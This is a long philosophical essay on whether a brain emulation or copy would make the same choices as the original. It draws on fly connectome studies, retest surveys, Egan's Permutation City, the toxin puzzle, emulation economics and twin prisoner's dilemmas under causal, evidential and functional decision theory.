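### When the copy is consistently wrong

Faults in a scan can do something worse than add noise. They can give the copy a different q. If the original chooses A with probability q and the copy does so with probability r, and the noise is independent, they agree with probability

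qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

If Ruth would refuse 99 times in 100 and her copy 95 times in 100, they agree 94 per cent of the time, so the fault does little harm. If Ruth would refuse 60 times in 100 and the copy 40, they agree 48 per cent of the time, slightly less often than two coin tosses would match. If a fault turned a firm refusal into an equally firm acceptance, so that Ruth would refuse 99 times in 100 and the copy only once, they would agree just 2 per cent of the time. Running the copy repeatedly would not reveal the fault, because it would give nearly the same answer every time.

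An emulation can keep r close to q only if it captures whatever gives Ruth her leanings, and nobody yet knows everything that includes. Whole brain emulation was largely theoretical when Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues describe what has happened since in three areas: recording the activity of living neurons, mapping the connections between them, and running the resulting model in a real or simulated body. They also grade brain models on a scale. A model at the top end has a complete and verified map of connections, many types of cell, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds or less. It also has several interacting systems of neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. No model they examined scores highly on every count.

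Researchers have made more progress mapping neurons than recording their activity. Complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human volume mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, and that people have fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 identified cells in it. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.

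To map a brain, technicians chemically fix it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under a microscope. If they did this to Ruth on Sunday night, only her copy could answer the telephone on Monday. Fixed tissue is also inactive, so the images would not show what her neurons had been doing when she fell asleep. The copy would presumably have her resolution only if it had already left a lasting trace in her neural connections or their chemistry.

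In 2026 several groups connected fly connectomes to simulated bodies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a demonstration by the company Eon Systems, which said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly. The company had published code for the brain model, which comes from earlier academic work, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body. After later online videos showed virtual flies playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into how people had made them. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the connectome did not carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. In some, extra training produced much of the behavior.

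Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided that objection by building a model without any training. They turned the connectome of one female fly into a network of 172,433 simple simulated neurons, kept the settings of an earlier brain model, and linked the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of the sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg neurons moved the legs. The team released twenty simulated flies into nine arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour. All twenty had the same wiring, but each had its own random input and starting conditions. On average they reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the team shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, the flies reached 18 per cent.

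The twenty flies were near copies of one another, so their success is direct evidence that different starting conditions and noise can lead to the same broad outcome, but weaker evidence that the emulation matches a real fly. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 nerve pathways outside the simulated body, all with known functions in the living animal, and seven met all the criteria the team had written down in advance. The escape pathway worked only after the team manually added an electrical connection missing from the wiring diagram. Each of two test odours activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, and the most active cells were largely the same for both odours. The team had to reduce one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength to bring the share of active cells into the natural range.

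The most telling fault is in steering. Activating a neuron called DNa02 on one side makes a living fly turn towards that side. In the model of Minnick and colleagues, activating the same neuron in an otherwise silent network raised the activity of the leg neurons on that side, which turns the simulated body the other way. This is a small-scale example of how a copy can have the right parts and respond reliably but in the wrong direction. The cause may lie partly in the rule that links neurons to legs.

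A connectome records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but Mineault explains that it does not give their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each neuron. He adds that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what flies do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. The omissions are therefore more serious for a human copy. A model of a typical fly may be good enough to simulate how flies find a smell, but Ruth's views about a particular employer are the sort of thing that differs from person to person. The fly experiments also don't test whether an emulation does what the individual fly it was copied from would have done.

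### People who face the same choice twice

Since nobody can copy a person, the nearest evidence comes from asking the same person the same questions twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, to have a standard for judging computer simulations of them. The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later.

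Very different patterns can produce an average like this. If every question had two possible answers and everyone were equally firm about all of them, 79.5 per cent agreement would correspond to a q of about 0.88. But the same average would result if people had completely settled views on 59 per cent of the questions and chose between the two answers at random, with equal odds, on the other 41 per cent. The second pattern would be much better for someone who wanted her copy to share her deepest commitments.

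The same participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they divided a sum with another person, decided whether to trust someone or repay trust, paid into a common pool and faced a prisoner's dilemma. Park and colleagues found that participants in a sample of 200 repeated the same choice only 53 per cent of the time. Many of the changes may have been modest, since people could choose from a range of amounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a participant's two choices differed by an average of 0.21.

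These percentages don't measure how often a person and her copy would agree. In two weeks, somebody can change her mind for good reasons, or lose her job and see the questions about work differently. Such changes make people's answers vary more than those of two copies would if they answered at the same moment. Memory can instead increase agreement, because someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, while a copy made before that answer would have no memory of it.

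Economists who study risk have used shorter gaps. John Hey (2001) gave people the same choices between gambles on several occasions. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked some questions several times in a row and told people in advance that the questions would repeat. Many people still changed their answers, though they probably hadn't changed their minds in the few moments between them. However, a person who knows that a question will be repeated can switch on purpose, for instance to spread her bets across the gambles. Ruth's copy has no earlier answer of her own to balance, so if people switch for this reason, repeated questioning would underestimate how often Ruth and her copy would agree.

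Identical twins share almost all their genes and usually a childhood, but they don't share memories or a brain state, so twins who disagree tell us little about what a copy made the night before would choose. If Ruth had a twin sister, the sister would not have spent Sunday evening resolving to refuse this job, and she might never have heard of the firm. Researchers have compared identical with non-identical twins in economic games to estimate how far genes explain the differences between people. These estimates don't measure how often twins agree. Like the strangers offered a banknote, twins could nearly always make the same choice even if genes explained none of the variation.

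The nearest natural case to a replay may be transient global amnesia, a condition in which a person suddenly stops forming new memories, usually for some hours. Patients often ask where they are or what has happened, hear the answer, forget it and ask again, sometimes in almost the same words and tone. Unlike in the two-week retest and the repeated gambles, each round begins with roughly the same stored past and no memory of the previous round. The resemblance is still loose, because the patient's brain is not working normally and her body and surroundings change between rounds. Most people in her position would also ask a question like "What happened?", so this is a firm choice, with q close to 1, and we can learn little from it about close calls. Observers are also more likely to remember and report strikingly similar repetitions than others.

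Language models can also simulate particular people, though a model that imitates someone is not an emulation of her brain. Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for about two hours and gave a language model the transcripts and survey answers, leaving out the answers it had to predict. In the updated version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8 per cent of people's survey answers, compared with 60.4 per cent when the model was given only facts such as age, sex and politics. A smaller model that the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 per cent. When people answered the questions again, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. That is a useful standard, but a predictor that always gave each person's most likely answer could exceed it, because people's own answers vary. In the economic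 games, the interviews did not improve predictions, and none of the prompted simulations did appreciably better than guessing the average for everyone.

The simulations were also too consistent. When Park and colleagues ran them through the games twice, the simulations repeated their own choices 87 to 89 per cent of the time, far more often than the people did. Two runs of a simulation can therefore agree with each other much more than either agrees with the person. Some other systems are far less consistent. *PICon* (2026) reports a test of persona agents, which are language models that play an assigned character. The testers asked the agents the same basic questions again in a new session, and average consistency scores were 0.92 for one group, 0.55 for another and 0.31 for a third. The testers then shuffled the questions and made two of the groups always pick the most likely next word,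 which removes deliberate randomness. The best group's score rose slightly to 0.95, but the worst group's fell to 0.15, so random word choice cannot have been the only cause of its inconsistency.

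## Does a firm resolution carry over to the copy?

Ruth and her copy both wake on Monday resolved to refuse the job, because Ruth made that resolution on Sunday, before the scan. They may not share resolutions made after it. Suppose that at seven o'clock Ruth lies in bed and resolves to ask the caller why so many people have left the firm. If her copy is still in the same state and has received the same input, the copy makes the same resolution at the same moment. But if a lorry has passed under only one of their windows, their inputs have differed, and the copy might not make that resolution.

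We can call Sunday's resolution inherited and the seven o'clock resolution mirrored. An inherited resolution is in both brains from the start, and each woman keeps it until she forgets it or gives it up, however different the two become. Each woman has to make a mirrored resolution for herself. The copy remembers Sunday, so she knows what Ruth resolved that evening, but she can only infer what the original resolved at seven.

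An inherited resolution may still lead the two women to act differently if it contains the word "I". When Ruth thinks "I will refuse", each woman later applies the thought to herself, and both can act on it because each has a telephone. If Ruth had resolved "I will pay my brother's debt out of my savings", only the original could do it. Attitudes can diverge in the same way. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers someone who cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people. Beforehand she cares equally about both, but afterwards each, with the same disposition, may care only about herself. Shulman concludes that the person would want to change her successors so that they cared equally about each other.

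### What a resolution does

People often settle part of a plan in advance, fill in the details later and act when the time comes, as Bratman describes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009). This lets them organise their lives and coordinate with others. If Ruth has decided to refuse the job, she can renew the lease on her flat, and her sister can stop looking for someone to feed the cat. Neither of them could rely on the plan if Ruth reconsidered it every hour, so intentions need some stability, meaning some resistance to reconsideration.

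The philosopher Richard Holton applies this idea to resolutions. He defines weakness of will as abandoning one's resolutions too readily, rather than as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A person can do the first without the second, because temptation often changes her judgement as well. At nine o'clock, having just heard the salary, Ruth may sincerely believe that she has been too hard on the firm. If she reconsiders then, she will probably accept and think she is acting for the best, so her resolution protects her only if she does not reconsider.

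Whether she leaves the question closed depends on how strongly she is disposed not to reconsider it. Her copy is equally disposed not to, but unless the disposition is very strong, chance may lead one of them to reconsider while the other keeps the resolution.

It is not obvious why anyone should keep a resolution that she would drop if she thought again. Hinchman (2017) asks why she should not simply act on how things look to her at the time. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two simple answers. One is that only Ruth's ranking of the options at nine o'clock counts, but then she gives in. The other is that only her Sunday ranking counts, but then she is like a machine locked into a plan and seems to have little to do as an agent on Monday.

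According to the same notes, Bratman's own solution adds a no-regret condition. It is rational to stick to a resolution only if, at the end of the plan, one would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having failed. Ruth meets the condition if, once the excitement about the money has passed, she would be glad to have refused and sorry to have accepted.

Hinchman criticises both Holton and Bratman. He thinks that someone who commits herself to a course of action expects her later self to be "swept along" by understanding her life as a kind of narrative. If he is right, copying could make a resolution unusually hard to keep, because the copy may discover that she isn't in the story she expected to continue.

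### Why Durham's Copies want to leave

Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a man discovering that he is a copy. Paul Durham wakes in June 2045 and then remembers that he arranged to become an emulation, or "Copy", for his own research. He had prepared for this moment and expected to go through panic, regret, analysis and acceptance, in that order. When he reaches regret, he starts looking for the menu that will shut him down.

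Four earlier Copies of Durham have shut themselves down, each within fifteen minutes of waking by its own sense of time. The original, who is still alive outside the simulation, concluded that he only needed to be more determined, and went back for another scan. The fifth Copy is three years older than the fourth and remembers being more committed than ever, but he notices that his determination now seems to be gone.

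He also works out why. Before the scan, he had drawn most of his resolve from thinking about the man who would remain flesh and blood. He told himself that he was learning to be content with that man's freedom, but he was also taking comfort in the thought that he himself would "remain" outside. That thought no longer comforts him when he wakes in the simulation, because somebody else is now living in his flat and spending his money.

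None of this conflicts with the proof that exact copies choose alike, because the original and the Copy have received different inputs. In the proof's notation, the original's next state is F(x, "I am still outside") and the Copy's is F(x, "I am the Copy"), where x is the state that the scanner recorded. Durham's last memory is of lying on a trolley at the clinic, and for a moment he hopes that he has merely forgotten going home. He speaks a password, and a control panel appears in mid-air. Its appearance shows him that he is the Copy, which a technician at the bedside could also have told him.

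The Copies also behave very much like one another. The original reran the earlier ones hundreds of times, altering their surroundings in the hope of finding a distraction that would stop them wanting to leave, but he never found one. All of them agree on what to do, and none does what the original intended. The earlier Copies were a much better guide to how the next one would react than his own feeling of resolve. Each had told him that he lacked the strength for the project, and he had ignored them all.

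Egan made these results up, so they are not evidence of how real emulations would behave. They do show how a copy can be faithful in every respect and still fail to do what the original resolved. The novel's statistics suggest the same explanation. Most of its Copies are of people who were very old or dying, and 15 per cent of these choose to shut down. Among Copies of young, healthy people, who know that they have a living body outside, the figure is 100 per cent. The simulation is equally strange for both groups, but Copies of people who were about to die have a stronger reason to put up with it.

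The fifth Copy fails to escape. The lever on his simulated parachute comes away in his hand, and he finds a note from the original in the pack. The night after the scan, the original decided that his preparations had been half-hearted, and he later found someone to disable the exit. He made that resolution after the copying and before the Copy was running, so the Copy neither inherited it nor made it independently. The Copy is horrified, but he has to admit that it is just what he would do. Because they are in different positions, the same stubbornness leads the Copy to try to leave and the original to prevent it.

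It is unclear whether the Copy is weak-willed. He had expected to panic, and abandoning a resolution because of the very feeling it was meant to withstand looks like a clear case of weakness. But he has also learned that one of the main thoughts behind the resolution is not true of him, which is a better reason to reconsider than panic. The no-regret condition is hard to apply because a Copy that shuts down cannot regret it later. The fifth Copy, who has to stay, showers, eats breakfast and walks in the simulated street. With the sun on his face, he begins to want to go on existing, though he still can't decide whether he would rather leave.

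Ruth's resolution is more likely to carry over than Durham's, because her distrust of the firm does not depend on whether she is the original or the copy. If a technician tells the copy what she is, she can go on distrusting the firm. But she might waver if Ruth had strengthened her resolve on Sunday by thinking about her savings, because the copy has none. A person can test whether a resolution would survive waking up as the copy by checking which of her reasons for it would still hold.

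### Resolving for both roles

Durham might have done better with a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation a person might be in. Before the scan, he could have resolved to run the experiment if he woke outside, and to stay and take part in it if he woke as the Copy. Both men would inherit the whole policy and each would follow the part that applied to him, so they would act differently while both keeping the resolution. When the Copy learned what he was, he would already have a plan. This assumes that each man can find out which one he is. Someone who has to choose without knowing her role faces a different problem.

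In a sense Durham already had such a policy. He knew that one of the two would wake inside the simulation, and he had even listed the emotions that one would feel. But he never fully intended the Copy's part. In his clearer moments he had told himself that if it was too bad, he could always end it. For the policy to work, he would have had to intend the Copy's part as well as the original's.

It may be difficult to resolve firmly to do something as the copy when the task is unpleasant and the benefits go to someone else. Suppose Ruth has a day's worth of tax forms to fill in. On Sunday she plans to make a copy who will do the forms on Monday and then be shut down, while the original goes to the beach. Both women will know which is which. Ruth can already imagine the copy seeing the forms and thinking that somebody else will get the beach and the tax refund. Can Ruth sincerely intend on Sunday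 to fill in the forms if she wakes as the copy?

### Can anyone intend what they will have no reason to do?

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises the same difficulty without copies. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin, and by the time you could drink it, the money will either be in your account or not.

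Getting rich this way is harder than it seems, because you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not now intend to drink. The billionaire's terms exclude arrangements that would make you drink, such as hiring someone to kill you if you refuse, or signing a contract to give all your money to a political party you hate if you refuse. They also exclude hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

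Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. If intending meant giving yourself an order, you could give it at midnight and collect the money. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so any number of reasons to have an intention will not help if you have no reason to do what you intend. He compares this with belief, since a large reward for believing that it is raining would not enable you to believe it on a sunny day.

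If Kavka is right, Ruth cannot sincerely intend to fill in the forms as the copy merely because the whole plan would be convenient. She needs to expect that, as the copy, she would have some reason to fill them in.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) thinks such a reason can come from the plan itself. He adapts an example from Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, I have no feelings about you, and once you have helped me I gain nothing by helping you. You are a good judge of sincerity and I am a poor liar. If I always choose whichever act will be best for me from then on, I cannot sincerely assure you that I will return your help. So you do not help me, and we both harvest alone.

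Gauthier's solution is to compare whole courses of action. Giving a sincere assurance and keeping it is better for me than giving none and harvesting alone. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still. This could happen, but I can't plan it, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. So keeping my word is part of the best course of action I can choose, and Gauthier considers that enough reason to turn up at your farm.

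Gauthier considers an objector who says that this is a reason to help you, but that the drawbacks of helping are a stronger reason not to. He replies that I would know this in advance, so my assurance would still be insincere. The objector then suggests that the reason to help outweighs the reason not to when I give the assurance, but no longer does when I have to act. That does not work either, because I can foresee the change.

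Gauthier's view implies that you should drink the toxin. If you intend to drink it and then do, you end up a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than neither intending nor drinking. On his view, you have reason to give up the plan only if carrying it out would leave you worse off than if you had never made it.

In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) accepts that the plan to drink the toxin is rational but denies that this makes drinking it rational. Gauthier calls the plan rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative. Levy argues that, by the same standard, we should compare the outcomes of drinking and not drinking, and by then you have the money either way. A rational course of action can therefore include an irrational act. Gauthier could reply that we would all be better off if we judged single acts by the plans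 they belong to, but Levy points out that a belief can be useful without being true.

Other philosophers have criticised the attempt to derive a reason for drinking from a reason for intending to drink. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's version and Edward McClennen's. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but the result is irrational, so a rational player cannot use it.

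Levy's objection seems sound about the afternoon, but it doesn't help you at midnight. If he is right, a person who sees clearly what she will have reason to do may be unable to win the money. Bratman's no-regret condition gives a similar result. Someone who drinks the toxin will not be glad the next day that she did, since she would have been just as rich without the illness. The condition therefore supports Ruth's resolution to refuse the job but not a resolution to drink the toxin.

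Even if Gauthier is right about the toxin, his argument may not apply to Ruth's copy. The person who drinks the toxin also has the million dollars, so she can agree that the plan has been good for her. Ruth's copy does the tax forms while the original goes to the beach. It isn't clear what to compare the copy's position with. Without the plan, Ruth would have spent Monday doing the forms herself and gone on living, which is better than doing them and being shut down. But without the plan, there would have been no copy. Gauthier's defence works for the copy only if she counts the original's gains as her own, or thinks that a day of tax forms is better than never existing.

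Kavka mentions people who could win the money honestly because they take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Levy argues that such a promise creates at most a practical obligation, which the pain of the toxin outweighs. Still, anyone with this pride would hate to break her word, and expects to feel the same way tomorrow. Both the copy and the original would inherit this pride, and it does not depend on which of them she turns out to be. If Ruth were such a person, she could sincerely intend to fill in the forms.

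### Testing copies and agreeing terms with them

Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Much of its advantage would come from making copies for short tasks and deleting them afterwards without the copies objecting. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties and dispositions, so an employer could test some copies thoroughly, by putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software, and rely on the results for the others.

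Under Shulman's proposal, the employer can test the copies instead of trusting what the emulation resolved before copying. Durham's repeated runs were such a test, and they gave a clear answer that he did not want. But the test has to include what the copies will learn about their position. Tests on an emulation that expects to survive the day don't show how a copy will behave when it learns it will be ended before then.

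Test results also go out of date, because copies have different experiences and their values may change. Shulman suggests that copies could consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. This would keep each copy close to the version that passed the tests, but it depends on another disposition, the willingness to accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already have views that would support this willingness. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. As he notes, the survey question concerned a person's successor, while a copy facing deletion would be making way for someone more like a sibling.

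In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) also expects emulations to use short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". A spur begins at the start of a working day and retires or ends by its close. He thinks emulations would regard a spur that ended as a part of themselves they had chosen not to remember, rather than as someone who had died. He also expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they cannot tell apart from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially loyally, even in a real emergency if it could not tell the difference.

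In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson doubts that copies need to share the values of a superorganism. Before being copied, an emulation could accept terms such as that each copy starts with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer pay for its computing. Hanson thinks that emulations who accept such deals peacefully would do somewhat better than others, but that peaceful acceptance would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism. He otherwise relies on property rights and contracts. The billionaire in the toxin puzzle forbids outside incentives of this sort. A copy that runs out of money will stop running whether or not it still agrees to the deal, so the arrangement can work even if the resolution fails.

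Hanson also points out a drawback of Shulman's method. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. Deleting the copies before their values drift would also lose the skills they had gained.

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, fiction written as a software manual from 2040, describes such an agreement in more detail. LoadBear died in 2028, and technicians later turned his frozen brain into an emulation that anyone may download and run. The Instrument is the set of terms on which his copies will cooperate. Whoever starts a copy must not torture it or load it with unreasonable debts, must give it a fair chance to pay off its debts or else set it free, and must let it contact certain outsiders. If the user breaks the terms, the copy considers itself free.

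A new copy has two reasons to keep its side of the bargain. First, the user can slow it down or delete it, and cooperation gives the user a reason not to. Second, LoadBear wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, and people are more likely to run him if his copies have a long record of keeping their word. Neither reason depends on Gauthier's argument, since both still apply after the copy has started. The second requires the copy to care what happens to other LoadBears.

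A fresh copy of LoadBear has never heard of the Instrument, so he doesn't inherit a resolution to follow it. His saved state holds his memories only up to his death, and his running copies agreed the terms and released that state to the public. A start-up script has to tell the fresh copy that he is an emulation and that the agreement is in force. The running copies are counting on him to accept it because they did, after starting from the same state and hearing similar news.

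Copies of LoadBear keep some of his commitments. While alive, he publicly committed to trying not to infringe other people's rights, and every copy remembers that. But the manual doesn't guarantee that a copy will accept everything. A copy that faces deletion without having consented will almost certainly resist for as long as it is running. Copies that have agreed to deletion try to leave a last message for the others. If they can't send one, some spend the remaining time in artificially induced bliss, while others choose their favourite scenery and music and try to end with dignity. LoadBear's copies have not yet found out why a copy chooses one or the other.

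## If my copy will do what I do, should I choose as if for both of us?

Suppose that on Monday morning Ruth and her copy each find two buttons beside the bed. The "cooperate" button sends the other woman $1,000,000. The "defect" button gives $1,000 to whoever presses it. The women cannot communicate, both know the rules, and each wants money only for herself. This is a twin prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

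Ruth may be certain that her copy will press the same button as she does. If she chooses as if for both of them, she compares only the two outcomes in which their choices match, and cooperates. She doesn't have to care about her copy to do this, because she would be cooperating to get her own million.

### Three ways to do the sum

A causal theorist points out that Ruth's button has no effect on her copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability c, then cooperating is worth c × $1,000,000 to Ruth and defecting is worth $1,000 more, as is taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, because a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. If Ruth reasons this way, so does her copy, and they get $1,000 each.

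An evidential theorist lets the probability of each outcome depend on which button Ruth presses. If the copy matches her with probability p, whichever button that is, the options are worth:

cooperate: p × $1,000,000

defect: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

Cooperating is worth more when p is above 0.5005. With an exact copy, p is 1, so Ruth is comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000, but a copy that matched her only slightly more often than a coin toss would also be enough. The threshold is low because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use payoffs that are closer together: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they differ. The threshold is then 0.75. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches you 90 per cent of the time.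 On the evidential calculation, cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into an act. Ruth and her copy carry out the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world carry out the same addition. If one correctly shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither causes the other's answer. The paper calls this relationship subjunctive dependence. Two things can match without it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

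The three theories calculate Ruth's expected winnings from an act a in different ways:

evidential: E(winnings | act = a)

causal: E(winnings | do(act = a))

functional: E(winnings | do(output = a))

E means "the expected value of", and the vertical bar means "given". The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws causes and effects as a diagram of arrows. To work out do(act = a), one sets the act to a, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest unchanged. No arrow leads from Ruth's button to her copy's, so the causal theorist leaves the copy's choice as it was. A functional theorist adds the output of the shared function to the diagram, with arrows to both women's acts, and sets that output instead. Ruth gets $1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate", because both women then cooperate, and $1,000 if it is "defect", so she cooperates.

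### From Nozick's twins to superrational players

Nozick's 1969 article on Newcomb's problem also described a prisoner's dilemma between twins. He presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles that usually agree: choose the act with the highest expected utility, and never choose an act that another act dominates.

Ten years later, the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same. He begins with a dilemma that has the same payoffs as Ruth's. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the other does not take his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, a person gets the million if and only if somebody predicts that he will not take his thousand. Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody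 even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the choice.

Lewis says the best way to predict a person's choice is to make a replica of the person, put it in a replica of their predicament, and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side.

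The fellow prisoner need not be a good replica for evidential and causal theorists to disagree about what to do. Lewis averages the probability that the two prisoners' choices match given that one takes the thousand and the probability that they match given that one does not. The theorists disagree whenever this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is again 0.5005.

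Lewis would take the thousand rather than cooperate, however alike the prisoners are and "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike". He therefore accepts that an exact copy will choose as he does and that his choice is evidence of the copy's, but he denies that either fact gives him a reason to cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter defended the opposite answer even for people who are not copies. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) introduced the dilemma to readers of *Scientific American*, and in his next column he proposed what he called superrationality. A superrational player assumes that other superrational players with the same problem will reach the same answer as she does. She therefore cooperates, because that is the best answer if they all give the same one.

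Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

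The result shows how much the argument depends on the players being alike. These friends were intelligent and had thought about the same puzzle, but they were much less alike than Ruth and her copy. Two of them picked at random would have made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, an evidential theorist would cooperate only if p, the probability that both players choose the same way, were at least 0.71.

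### Is it rational to defect against an exact copy?

The simplest argument for cooperating is that causal theorists count outcomes that cannot happen. If Ruth is 99 per cent sure that her exact copy will defect, a causal theorist values cooperating at $10,000, which is one per cent of $1 million. But if Ruth did cooperate, her copy would cooperate too, and she would get the full million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal theorists ignore a logical connection because it is not a causal one.

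Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism using a causal theorist called Carl, who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Carl says he would have left with nothing if he had taken only one box, but that could only have happened if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

A causal theorist can agree that this case will never occur. In a deterministic world, most claims about what would have happened concern cases that the past and the laws of nature rule out. If Ruth took her umbrella to work and stayed dry, we still say that she would have got wet without it. We imagine a small change, the umbrella left in the hall, and keep the rain as it was. The causal theorist treats the buttons the same way, changing what Ruth's hand does and keeping the distant copy as she was. In this sense, Ruth would have been $1,000 richer if she had defected. According to Soares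 and Fallenstein, Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Joyce (2002) agree with Lewis that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy.

The disagreement is about what to keep fixed when we imagine Ruth choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imagining a change in her act without a change in the function behind it is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the correct answer is still 7336. They also point out that dominance depends on what we keep fixed. Defecting dominates if we keep the copy's act fixed, whereas cooperating dominates if we keep the match between the two acts fixed. Causal theorists therefore cannot use dominance as an independent argument for their view, but their opponents do not refute them merely by keeping the match fixed.

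Each side has thought experiments that make its answer seem obvious. One that supports defecting is adapted from Drescher's discussion of Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real*. Suppose a friend of Ruth's can see which button her copy has pressed. Whatever he sees, he will think Ruth should defect, and she knows this without asking him. But if the two rooms are alike, the copy has a friend too, and if both women take this advice they get $1,000 each. If only Ruth has a friend, and he tells her what he sees, she has received an input that her copy has not, so she can no longer be sure they will choose the same way.

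Drescher also suggests practising Newcomb's problem with play money. Ruth could practise with her buttons. In every round she finds that her copy has made the same choice as she has, even when she changes her mind at the last moment. After a hundred rounds she would probably press "cooperate" for real money without hesitation. A causal theorist can still say that she would have got $1,000 more in every round by defecting. Drescher thinks that an act can be a means to something it does not cause, so he can accept what she seems to learn from practising. Practice would be less instructive with a near copy, because the two might often differ when they were pressing buttons on a whim with nothing at stake, yet nearly always match when the money was real.

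Cooperators also end up richer. Joyce (1999) answers this argument in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque box empty, but taking both is still the best they can do in that situation. This reply is harder to apply to Ruth's buttons, because nobody set out to reward cooperators. A causal theorist could say that a cooperator is lucky to face another cooperator, from whom she could have won $1,001,000. But she faces a cooperator because her opponent decides exactly as she does, and if she had been someone who would take advantage of a cooperator, her copy would have been too.

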